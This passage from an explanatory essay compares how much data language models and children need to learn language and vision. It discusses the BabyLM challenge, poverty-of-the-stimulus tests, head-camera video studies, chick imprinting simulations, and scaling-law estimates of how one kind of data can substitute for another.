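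- Children show what they know by talking, pointing or acting out a sentence, and models by assigning probabilities.

### The BabyLM challenge

The best-known experiment of this kind for text is the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023. Entrants may train on up to 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million words in the Strict-Small track. The reference child's 19 million words fall between the two limits. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the limits apply to words, not tokens.

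At first the organisers did not limit how often a model could train on the same text, arguing that people can also return to their memories of what they have heard. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that the organisers never justified this assumption. In 2025 the organisers limited total exposure, including repeats, to 100 million words in Strict-Small and a billion in the other tracks. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that dozens or hundreds of repeats are implausible for a child and that longer training had improved results in 2024, which favoured teams with more computing power. BabyLM's 2026 rules keep a limit of ten passes. A Strict-Small model can therefore still be exposed to five times as many words as the reference child, from a corpus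 about half the size of the child's total.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical detail, as in "the cups are hot" and "the cups is hot," and the model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists other official tests for 2026. They cover a model's knowledge of the world, its ability to keep track of objects, and how well it predicts people's reading times and the ages at which children learn words. For some tasks, the testers first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples with answers. In 2025, they used up to 10,000 examples per task, in addition to the words the model was already trained on.

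GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, had the highest BLiMP scores that Bazin and colleagues found. It learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. It scored 81 percent when trained on 10 million words and 86 percent when trained on 100 million, so ten times as much text added only five points. Individual adults choose the expected sentence in close to 90 percent of pairs, and their pooled judgements reach 96 percent. A model can therefore come fairly close to adults on this test with about five times the reference child's words, although GPT-BERT also made repeated passes over its text.

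Changing the model can improve scores more than a tenfold increase in training text. For the 2025 round, the BabyLM organisers retrained GPT-BERT on the standard BabyLM text, alongside GPT-2, an older OpenAI design that only predicts the next word. The best version of GPT-BERT averaged 57.3 across the language tasks with 10 million words, while GPT-2 averaged 55.4 with 100 million. The number of words a model needs to reach a given score therefore depends partly on its training method.

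Progress since then has been slow. In 2025, no competition entry in the Strict track beat the retrained GPT-BERT, whose best version averaged 63.0, compared with 58.4 for the track's winner. In Strict-Small, the winner was one point ahead. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best English BLiMP score of 80.75 percent, at about 100 million words, on the interim leaderboard of 6 May 2026. That is lower than GPT-BERT's score in 2024, though later entries may have done better.

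The word limit also leaves entrants free to choose their own text. Only a third of GPT-BERT's 2024 training mix came from the BabyLM corpus, and another third was Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model. Bazin and colleagues estimate that about 19 percent of the mix was transcribed speech and 10 percent was speech to children. The 2026 rules also let a model learn from a teacher model's feedback, and the limit doesn't count the text the teacher was trained on. In 2025, when models with teachers had a separate track, the best entry averaged 54.4, so the teachers' feedback did not make up for the student's small amount of text.

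Bazin and colleagues also infer that language models and children compute differently. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. The researchers argue that if models learned syntax as children do, making the input more like a child's should have affected the scores. They may be right, but their evidence covers only models, because no one has tested how much worse children would do if they learned from Wikipedia.

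### Rules that children rarely hear

BLiMP mostly tests grammar that appears in any large text. Rules for which children hear almost no examples are a harder case. For example, to turn "the dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can," which belongs to the main clause, rather than "is," which comes first. Children very rarely hear sentences that would teach them the difference, yet they learn the rule. According to the poverty of the stimulus argument, they must therefore be born with knowledge that guides them to it.

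*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* introduces POSH-Bench, a test of four such cases. Besides questions, it covers binding, islands, and "wanna." Binding requires "herself" to refer to the girl in "the boy said the girl likes herself." Islands are clauses from which a question can't take a word, which is why "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is ungrammatical. "Wanna" can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

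The researchers matched the number of words a child receives, and they matched the kind of language more closely than BabyLM does. About three quarters of the text in their corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words is transcribed speech, including film subtitles. The 100-million-word corpus has more written text. They trained several kinds of model and tested each on 4,500 sentence pairs. Transformers, the design behind current language models, were the most successful. The table gives their scores next to results from earlier experiments with children.

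| Rule | Model, 10 million words (%) | Model, 50 million words (%) | Model, 100 million words (%) | Younger children (%) | Older children (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55 | 54 | 52 | 38 (about 3 to 4½) | 80 (about 4½ to 6) |
| Binding | 53 | 62 | 73 | 58 (4 to 4½) | 89 (6 to 6½) |
| Islands | 68 | 76 | 82 | 55 to 67 (3 to 4) | 78 to 93 (4 to 5) |
| "Wanna" | 65 | 75 | 92 | no figures by age | no figures by age |

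The percentages for models and children aren't directly comparable, because the models chose between two sentences, where guessing gives 50 percent, while the children had to produce sentences or act them out. The changes in scores are more informative. Children's scores on questions rose from 38 to 80 percent within about a year and a half, but the models' scores didn't improve with ten times as many words.

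Training on much more text does help. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, scored 79 percent on questions. Its training text comes to about 6 billion words, more than 300 times the reference child's total, if we assume the same bytes per word as in OLMo 2's web pages.

The researchers also trained models on text without the sentences that directly illustrate the rules for questions and binding, which made no consistent difference. With 10 million words, the models still scored above chance on all four rules, so they must have learned something from related sentences. The researchers take this as evidence against the claim that such rules can only come from innate syntax. Bazin and colleagues count the same study among those showing that language models have not refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument. The results fit both readings, because a score of 56 percent over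 thousands of pairs is very unlikely to be luck, but nobody would say that a child with that score had learned the rule.

The researchers tested whether three changes could help close the gap for models trained on 10 million words. They trained one model on nested brackets before any English, steered another's attention towards the grammatical structure of each sentence, and gave a third a short memory that lengthened during training. Steering attention and limiting memory improved scores on general grammar tests, but none of the changes helped consistently on POSH-Bench. Because all the models learned from text alone, these results leave open whether they lacked the right built-in knowledge or the right experience.

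The study also shows that a matched word count guarantees little. Models trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored 26 percent on "wanna," far below chance, probably because the word almost never appears there.

### Word learning that speeds up

Frank also matched words, but compared how fast children and models improve instead of their final performance. The largest amount of text he gave his small GPT-2 models, 24 million words, is roughly the total a child has received by age three. In his formula, the odds that a child says a word rise with age raised to the power κ. This exponent, his measure of acceleration, was above 10 for children and near 1 for the models. The children were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese, and a parent of each had filled in at least three checklists of words at different ages. One checklist isn't enough, because a large vocabulary at 20 months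 could come from an early start or a recent spurt.

With κ at 11.5, the odds grow about 2,900-fold between 12 and 24 months, but with κ at 1 they would only double. When Frank held κ at 1, the formula fitted badly. Its estimates of the age at which half of children say a given word ranged from 5 months to 21 years, although the checklists covered only ages 8 to 36 months.

For the models, he measured how surprising each checklist word was in context after different amounts of training and fitted an S-shaped curve whose steepness has the same units as κ. The steepness stayed near 1 both during one model's training and across models trained on different amounts of text.

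The two measurements differ because a parent reports whether a child says "cup", while a model only predicts the word. Frank therefore also fitted the children's data with the type of curve used for the models, and the children's values were still far higher. Narrowing the range of word difficulty on the checklist did not change the children's result.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain. A longer version of the formula includes the rate at which adults talk to the child, and that rate has no exponent. On this account, a child who hears twice as much speech has twice the odds of saying a word at the same age, while a child who is twice as old has thousands of times the odds. The acceleration is therefore tied to age, and more words alone would not produce it. Frank suggests that memory and processing speed improve as children mature, and that children use the language they already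 know to learn more. Both explanations may be right. Language models do not mature, and ordinary training may give them little chance to learn how to learn.

Studying adopted children helps separate the effects of age from those of exposure to a language. In *Starting Over* (2007), Jesse Snedeker, Joy Geren and Carissa Shafto followed children adopted from China into American families between the ages of about two and a half and five and a half. Their English vocabularies went through much the same early stages as an infant's, but faster. An older learner can therefore learn more from the same amount of exposure to a new language. Maturity isn't the only possible reason, because these children had already learned much of another language.

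Frank's study can't show that every model would lack acceleration, because he trained only one design in a standard way, without visual input or conversation. He also notes that his argument is based on how well a formula fits, not on an experiment that changed children's input.

### Sixty-one hours from one child's camera

Researchers who train models on video usually match hours. Much of this work uses SAYCam, a collection of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week from the age of six months. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake used 61 hours of one boy's recordings, made when he was 6 to 25 months old. That is about one percent of his waking time in that period.

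The training data paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and utterance had occurred at the same moment, and less similar when they had not. The network for frames had already been trained on the boy's video without any words.

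To test the model, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the boy's recordings, only one of which showed a ball. It chose correctly 62 percent of the time over 22 categories, where guessing would give 25 percent. A version trained on shuffled pairs of frames and utterances scored near chance, so the model had learned from which words and views occurred together. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67 percent. It was trained on more than 10,000 times as many captions as the boy's model had utterances, but it was not trained on footage from his home. The boy's model scored only 35 percent on photographs of single objects against a plain background.

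A general-purpose learner can thus link some words to objects using a small part of one child's experience. It had help that the boy lacked, because a transcriber had turned the sound into separate words, which infants have to find for themselves. The boy's choices had also shaped the video, because the camera moved with his head. The model benefited when he turned towards a ball, but it couldn't look again or reach for the ball. The camera didn't record his eye movements, so the training data didn't show which part of the frame he was looking at.

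The recorded hours were also an imperfect sample of his day. They contain roughly 250,000 words, or about 4,100 an hour, more than three times the reference child's rate. The model received 0.4 percent of the hours in the reference child's first four years but 1.3 percent of the words.

*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (Vong and Lake, 2025) tested whether one talkative household might explain the result. It used automatic transcription on more than 500 hours of recordings from all three SAYCam children. Models trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with objects, though what they learned varied from child to child. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025), Xueyi Ke and colleagues examined the original model and found units that responded to kinds of object whose names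 were not in its vocabulary. A test based on words therefore understates what the model learned from the video.

### From a million years to about two

None of these models sees as well as a person. Emin Orhan has published two estimates of how many more hours they would need, and the estimates differ by a factor of at least 400,000.

*How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need in order to achieve human-level object recognition?* (2021) trained models on increasing amounts of everyday video, much of it from head cameras, and measured how well they then recognised the objects in ImageNet. Extending the trend suggested that the models would need between a million and a billion years of video to reach human accuracy, depending on the training method.

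Such extrapolations are very sensitive to the slope of the trend. Suppose a model has trained on 1,000 hours of video and is 40 percentage points short of human accuracy. If every tenfold increase in video adds 5 points, the model needs eight tenfold increases to close the gap, or 10^11 hours, which is about 11 million years. If every tenfold increase adds 10 points, it needs only four, or about 1,100 years. In this hypothetical case, a modest improvement in the learner can shrink the estimate by a factor of 10,000.

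In *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity with human-like visual experience* (2023), Orhan varied the model size and image resolution as well as the amount of video. He also used a newer training method in which the model fills in hidden parts of each frame. His new estimate was that a model with 2.5 billion parameters would need 20,000 hours of video, with frames of 952 by 952 pixels, to reach human-level object recognition. That is 2.3 years of continuous video. At eleven waking hours a day, it is about five years, or 1.25 times the reference child's total.

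The human side of the comparison hardly changed between the papers. The earlier estimate measured how poorly models of one size, given small images, use additional video, so it did not describe a property of the video itself. The later estimate is risky because it extrapolates well beyond Orhan's measurements in model size, amount of video and image resolution. His largest model had 633 million parameters, and he used at most 5,000 hours of video and 476-pixel frames.

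ImageNet is also an odd benchmark for models trained on a child's experience. More than a hundred of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds, which few four-year-olds could name. A model can match human accuracy on ImageNet and still miss much of what a child sees in a scene, such as whether a cup is about to fall.

Orhan and Lake took a less speculative approach in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024). They trained models on 200 hours of video from one child. On average, the best reached about 70 percent of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet. Two hundred hours is little more than one percent of the reference child's waking time, so there is a lot of room to improve with more video, but the result doesn't show how quickly performance would rise.

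### Everyday recordings and curated data

More and sharper video has since become available. The first release of BabyView, described by Bria Long and colleagues in *The BabyView Dataset* (2024), has 493 hours of video from children aged six months to five years. Its cameras have a taller field of view than earlier ones and motion sensors that record the child's head movements.

Long and colleagues trained language and vision models on these recordings. The models improved with more data but did worse than models trained on curated collections, especially in vision. At 30 frames a second, 493 hours of video would contain 5.3 × 10^7 frames, about 40 times the number of photographs in ImageNet's standard training set, but most of those frames nearly repeat one another.

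The experiment can't show whether children would also learn better from curated photographs. It doesn't reproduce one child's experience either, because the hours come from many children and amount to only 3 percent of the reference child's waking time.

Researchers have begun to ask which features of everyday recordings make them hard to learn from. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience using multimodal language models* (2025), Alvin Tan and colleagues found that moments when someone names an object in plain view are rare in infants' recordings compared with the image collections that developers use. In *BabyVLM* (2025), Shengao Wang and colleagues rewrote the captions of existing images in simple, child-directed language and trained models on a set about the size of SAYCam. These models did better than models trained on SAYCam alone on tests designed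 around infants' abilities. Since the amount was the same, the difference must come from the content, though captions written for the purpose are easier material than most children get.

The same problem appears with sound. Infants gradually get better at telling apart the speech sounds of their own language. In *Modeling early phonetic acquisition from child-centered audio data*, Marvin Lavechin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns by predicting upcoming sound would do so too. It did when it learned from audiobooks, but not when it learned from recordings made by devices that children wore, which were full of noise, overlapping voices and echo. The model succeeded on those recordings after the researchers made it attend only to speech and ignore differences between speakers, pitches and rooms. How much a learner gains from an hour of sound can therefore depend heavily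 on what it already knows to ignore.

### Newborn chicks and models in the same room

A child's camera records a small sample of the child's life, and nobody can control the rest, but researchers can control nearly everything a newborn chick sees. Justin Wood's laboratory hatches chicks in darkness and moves them to chambers where the only objects are on display screens. In the first week, each chick sees a single computer-generated object turning back and forth through a narrow range of angles. Chicks become attached to the object, much as they would to a mother hen. In the second week, two screens show different objects, and the researchers record which one the chick stays near. If the chick keeps choosing its own object when it is shown from new angles, the chick can recognise more than the particular views it learned.

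In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood rebuilt these chambers in a video game engine. A simulated chick moved through them, recording what it would see. For each condition, the researchers collected 80,000 images at ten a second and used them to train vision transformers, a type of network that many developers consider especially dependent on large datasets. The networks received no labels and learned to represent images similarly when they came close together in time.

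The trained networks could tell the objects apart from new angles, as the chicks had. The researchers put a chick's visual input at 430,000 images a day. At that rate, the networks had received less than 3 percent of the images a chick receives in its first week, though they went over their images repeatedly. Pandey and colleagues conclude that vision transformers do not need more data than newborn visual systems.

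Here the experimenters matched the kind of visual input far more closely than anyone has managed with children, and the supposed gap in data disappeared. Part of the gap in other comparisons may therefore come from showing the two learners different things. But the networks had to distinguish only two objects, while a network trained on ImageNet has to distinguish a thousand categories, and success at the first task does not predict how much data the second requires.

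The match was also incomplete. A real chick chooses where to walk and look, whereas the simulated one did not move in order to learn. In the tests, the chicks chose a screen without any instruction, but the researchers read out what the networks had learned by training a simple classifier on labelled images of the objects. The classifier shows that the networks' descriptions contained the information needed to tell the objects apart, but not that a network would use that information unprompted, as a chick does when it walks to the familiar object.

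A chick's visual system also begins to organise itself inside the egg, before any light reaches it, while the networks started from random values. To measure how much this head start helps, researchers could give networks a similar one and test whether they then learn from fewer images. Researchers can't control a child's visual experience in the same way, because they would have to decide everything the child sees from birth.

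## Measuring how much of one kind of data replaces another

A researcher who matches a model's input to a child's must choose a unit in advance. Researchers can instead measure an exchange rate, the amount of one kind of data that replaces a given amount of another at equal performance. They can then tell from the learner's results how many words an image or an hour of sound replaces, without converting either to bytes.

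### How to find an exchange rate

Suppose a researcher trains a model on text alone and tests it. It gets 40 percent of the questions wrong after 10 million words, 36 percent after 20 million and 32 percent after 40 million. The researcher then trains the same model on 10 million words plus a million images, and it gets 36 percent wrong. Adding the million images lowered the error rate as much as adding 10 million words, so each image replaced ten words on average.

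The rate may be different for a learner that already has more text. Say that adding the same images to 20 million words cuts the errors from 36 to 35 percent. Each doubling of the text removes four points, so text alone would reach 35 percent at

20 × 2^(1/4) = 23.8 million words.

An image is now worth fewer than four words. If the images made the model worse, the rate would be negative.

Images often come with captions, which can confound the experiment because a model may learn from the caption instead of the picture. The text-only model therefore has to be trained on the same captions.

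### English in place of Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much code written in the programming language Python a model can do without if it has already read English. They trained some models on Python alone. They trained others on English first and then fine-tuned them on Python. For each of these, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the English. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

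D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where D_F is the number of Python characters in the fine-tuning data and N is the number of parameters. For English followed by Python, k is 1.9 × 10^4, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

D_T = 1.9 × 10^4 × 9.7 × 774 = 1.4 × 10^8 characters,

or about 470 times the Python that the model received. For the same case, Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 directly off their measured curves, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two for a single model. The English text came to 2.4 × 10^10 characters. By the formula, about 170 characters of English therefore replaced one of Python.

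A model ten times larger gains 2.4 times as much effective data from the same English text. With ten times as much Python, the factor of 470 falls to about 72. Replacing half of the first-stage text with code in other programming languages nearly quadrupled the effective data transferred for the 40-million-parameter model. For small models with plenty of Python, training on English first hurt performance, and they never caught up with models trained on Python alone.

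Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python, and their formula works only when Python is scarce. It also puts no limit on what a larger model can transfer. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a formula with such a limit:

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E,

where L is the loss, p is the number of pre-training steps and f is the number of fine-tuning examples. More pre-training shrinks the term with p towards zero but leaves G, the "transfer gap". If G is above zero, even unlimited English can't bring the amount of Python needed for a good result down to nothing.

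### Kinds of data that help or hinder each other

In those experiments the model met one kind of data after the other. When it learns from both at once, they also compete for its parameters. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained models on text, speech, images, code and other data, separately and in pairs. For an equal mix of two kinds, they fitted

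L(N, D₁, D₂) = [L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)]/2 − C + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β.

Half the sum in square brackets is the average loss of two separately trained models. C is the most that combining the two kinds of data can reduce that loss. The last two terms are the loss added by learning both at once, which shrinks as the model and its data grow. Training on the mixture is better than separate training once C exceeds this added loss.

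For speech and text, the formula predicted that a joint model would match separate models with the least compute at 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter joint model on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate models for speech and text. Because the formula averages the two losses, it can't show which kind of data helped with the other.

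*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) estimated the two directions separately, using 268 training runs on text, images and audio. Images made models worse at learning text. By the paper's formula, adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the effect of about 51 billion of the text tokens, an exchange rate of about −0.5. Audio had no reliable effect on text. In the other direction, text made models worse at generating images but better at understanding them, so the sign of the exchange rate depended on the test.

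In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found no such harm to text. They trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and another on the same amount of text plus as much video. The model with video predicted ordinary web text slightly better, but did slightly worse on a collection of notes that differed more from its training text. Adding captioned images did the most harm, which the researchers suspect came from the wording of the captions, not the pictures. Their models had some separate layers for text and vision, while Khandelwal and colleagues used the same parameters for everything, which may partly explain the disagreement.

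Text seems to help with images more reliably than images help with text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on 50 billion image tokens and between zero and 200 billion language tokens. Each increase in language data improved the models' understanding of images on every measure.

Repeated data can also be compared with new data. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass over the same images is worth 63 percent as much as new images, a third pass 23 percent and a fifth 3 percent. Their models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and may gain less from repeats than models that use all of them.

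### Whether images can stand in for words

Frank listed rich sensory experience among the possible reasons why children need so few words. If what a child sees replaces text, the required exchange rate depends on which model the child has to match. The reference child has made 1.7 × 10^8 fixations. Each would have to replace about half a word to match a model trained on 10^8 words, or about 130,000 words to match one trained on the reference corpus.

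In 2024, the BabyLM organisers added an image track, in which about half of the 100 million words came paired with pictures. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. This shows how hard it is to use the images, but it doesn't measure how much text they can replace. That requires a comparison with training on the same text without pictures.

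Theodor Amariucai and Alex Warstadt had made such a comparison a year earlier, in *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2023). They varied the amounts of text and images independently to see how much text the images could replace. The images didn't harm the models' language, but they didn't consistently improve it. The researchers had the resources for only a small number of training runs, so they may have missed a modest benefit.

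Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas studied word meanings, where pictures are more likely to help. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2024), they trained several kinds of model with and without images and tested, for example, how well word similarity in the models matched people's judgments. Images helped almost only when there was little text, and the benefit sometimes disappeared when the model could also learn from the surrounding words.

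The same three researchers later designed a training method that ties individual words to pictures. *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024) reports that the method lowered perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among) by about 5 percent. On the curve Frank fitted to small models trained on talk with children, an improvement of that size at 24 million words is equivalent to adding between a tenth and a fifth more text. That is useful to a developer, but far less than a factor of a million.

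In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the images more carefully. They trained pairs of models at six sizes, each on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. In each pair, one model received the images and the other received blank padding in their place. Everything else, including the captions, was identical.

On text without pictures, the two models' losses never differed by more than 0.13 percent, and on average the images made no difference. By the Chinchilla formula for loss, even the largest gain from the images would help the largest model only as much as about 4 percent more text. The images did help the models predict the accompanying text, by up to 8 percent.

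The images also helped on some tests that Wu and colleagues gave entirely in words. The largest model showed the steadiest gains in working out where things are, navigating and planning a series of steps. Its average over 15 general language tests hardly changed. The exchange rate between images and text would therefore be near zero for general language and above zero for directions around a room, so a single rate would not describe both.

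### What a null result leaves open

Wu and colleagues trained their models on 10,000 times as many text tokens as the reference child receives. If images help mainly when text is scarce, as Zhuang and colleagues found, a test with that much text would miss most of the benefit. But experiments with a child's amount of text usually use small models, in which different kinds of data compete most. The results might differ for a model trained on that little text but large enough to benefit from both text and images.

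The number of matched pairs may also matter. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) gave models pictures and recordings of digits. One answer required adding the digit in the picture to the digit in the recording and giving the last digit of the sum, so neither was useful alone. The models stayed at chance until they had about 2,900 matched pairs and had trained on pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. A researcher testing below that threshold would have concluded that combining sight and sound was useless. Extra unpaired pictures or recordings never helped with this answer.

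The infants Clerkin and Smith studied at mealtimes seldom heard the names of what they saw, so a child may have far fewer useful pairs than fixations. But those pairs may be better than captioned web photographs. A toddler who turns a cup around while a parent talks about it gets many views of one object while interested in it. None of the image experiments gave a model data like this.

There is also little reason to expect pictures to improve scores on some tests. Many BabyLM scores measure grammar, which blind people learn without sight.

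Data other than language can also replace language. In an experiment described in the blog post Byrnes was replying to, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of computer-generated patterns, in which cells on a grid change according to hidden rules. The model then learned from ordinary text better than one that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. At that stage of training, a token of patterns was worth more than ten tokens of language. The patterns contain no facts about the world, so the model probably benefited from practice in working out a rule and applying it. Current methods may simply be poor at getting something equally useful out of pictures.

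### What unlimited parameters would save

A larger model usually needs less data to reach the same loss, and the brain has more synapses than any model is known to have parameters. Could size explain why people need so few words? Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, argues that it can't. He relies on the Chinchilla formula for loss, which is usually written as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

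with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These exponents are unrelated to those for transfer from English to Python. More parameters (N) don't shrink the term with the training tokens (D).

Patel starts from a model that makes the best use of its computing power, which is proportional to N × D. At that point, shifting a little computing power from data to parameters, or back, brings no gain. This requires

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β,

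so the parameter term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. Together they add 1.82 data terms to the minimum loss E.

Now give the model unlimited parameters. The parameter term vanishes, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the loss. Because that term falls as D^β rises, the data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to about ten. He estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters and the brain has 100 trillion synapses, a twentyfold difference. Increasing parameters by that much would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5.

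He adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. The table shows the same calculation with exponents from other experiments. The corrected Chinchilla exponents come from Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who re-analysed the original data in 2024.

| Experiments | Data | α | β | Largest saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Text | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Chinchilla, corrected | Text | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7 times |
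| Khandelwal and colleagues | Text | 0.34 | 0.34 | 8 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Images | 0.50 | 0.51 | 4 times |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Text | 0.18 | 0.22 | 38 times |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Images | 0.13 | 0.13 | about 200 times |

For text, the saving ranges from 7 to 38 times, so Patel's figure is less certain than he suggests. Still, all these figures are far below a million.

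The ratio also depends on which model is the starting point. Developers often train small models on far more text than is optimal under the formula, because small models are cheaper to run. With Chinchilla's constants, a model with unlimited parameters would need only about 1 percent of the reference corpus to match a model with 8 billion parameters trained on all of it. Part of a large ratio between such a small model and a child may therefore reflect a commercial choice. But a hundredfold saving in data would only reduce a ratio of a million to ten thousand.

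Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. For a child to learn as much from 2.5 × 10^7 tokens as the formula predicts for 3 × 10^13, the child's curve would need a different B or β. With the same β, the child's B would have to be about 50 times smaller, and the child would need about a millionth of the data at every level of performance. With the same B, the child's β would have to be 0.51 instead of 0.28, just above the limit of one half that Aghajanyan and colleagues give for models of this type. The ratio would then be small at first and grow with the amount learned, so no single ratio could describe the child's efficiency.

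Both cases assume that a formula fitted to language models also describes human learning. The Chinchilla experiments used between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, at least 200 times what the reference child has heard, so applying the formula to a child means extrapolating far below that range. Byrnes thinks the account of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent but wrong. He points out, for example, that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. If he is right, there is no fixed conversion between synapses and parameters either, and we can't use the formula to estimate how much a larger brain helps.

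Loss is also an awkward measure for people. According to the post that Byrnes answered, language models from 2022 were already better than people at predicting the next token. People have not matched the models on the one ability that the Chinchilla formula covers, so a ratio of a million can't be their advantage in efficiency. They may have that advantage in other abilities, such as understanding a request to pass the cup, but the formula doesn't cover those.
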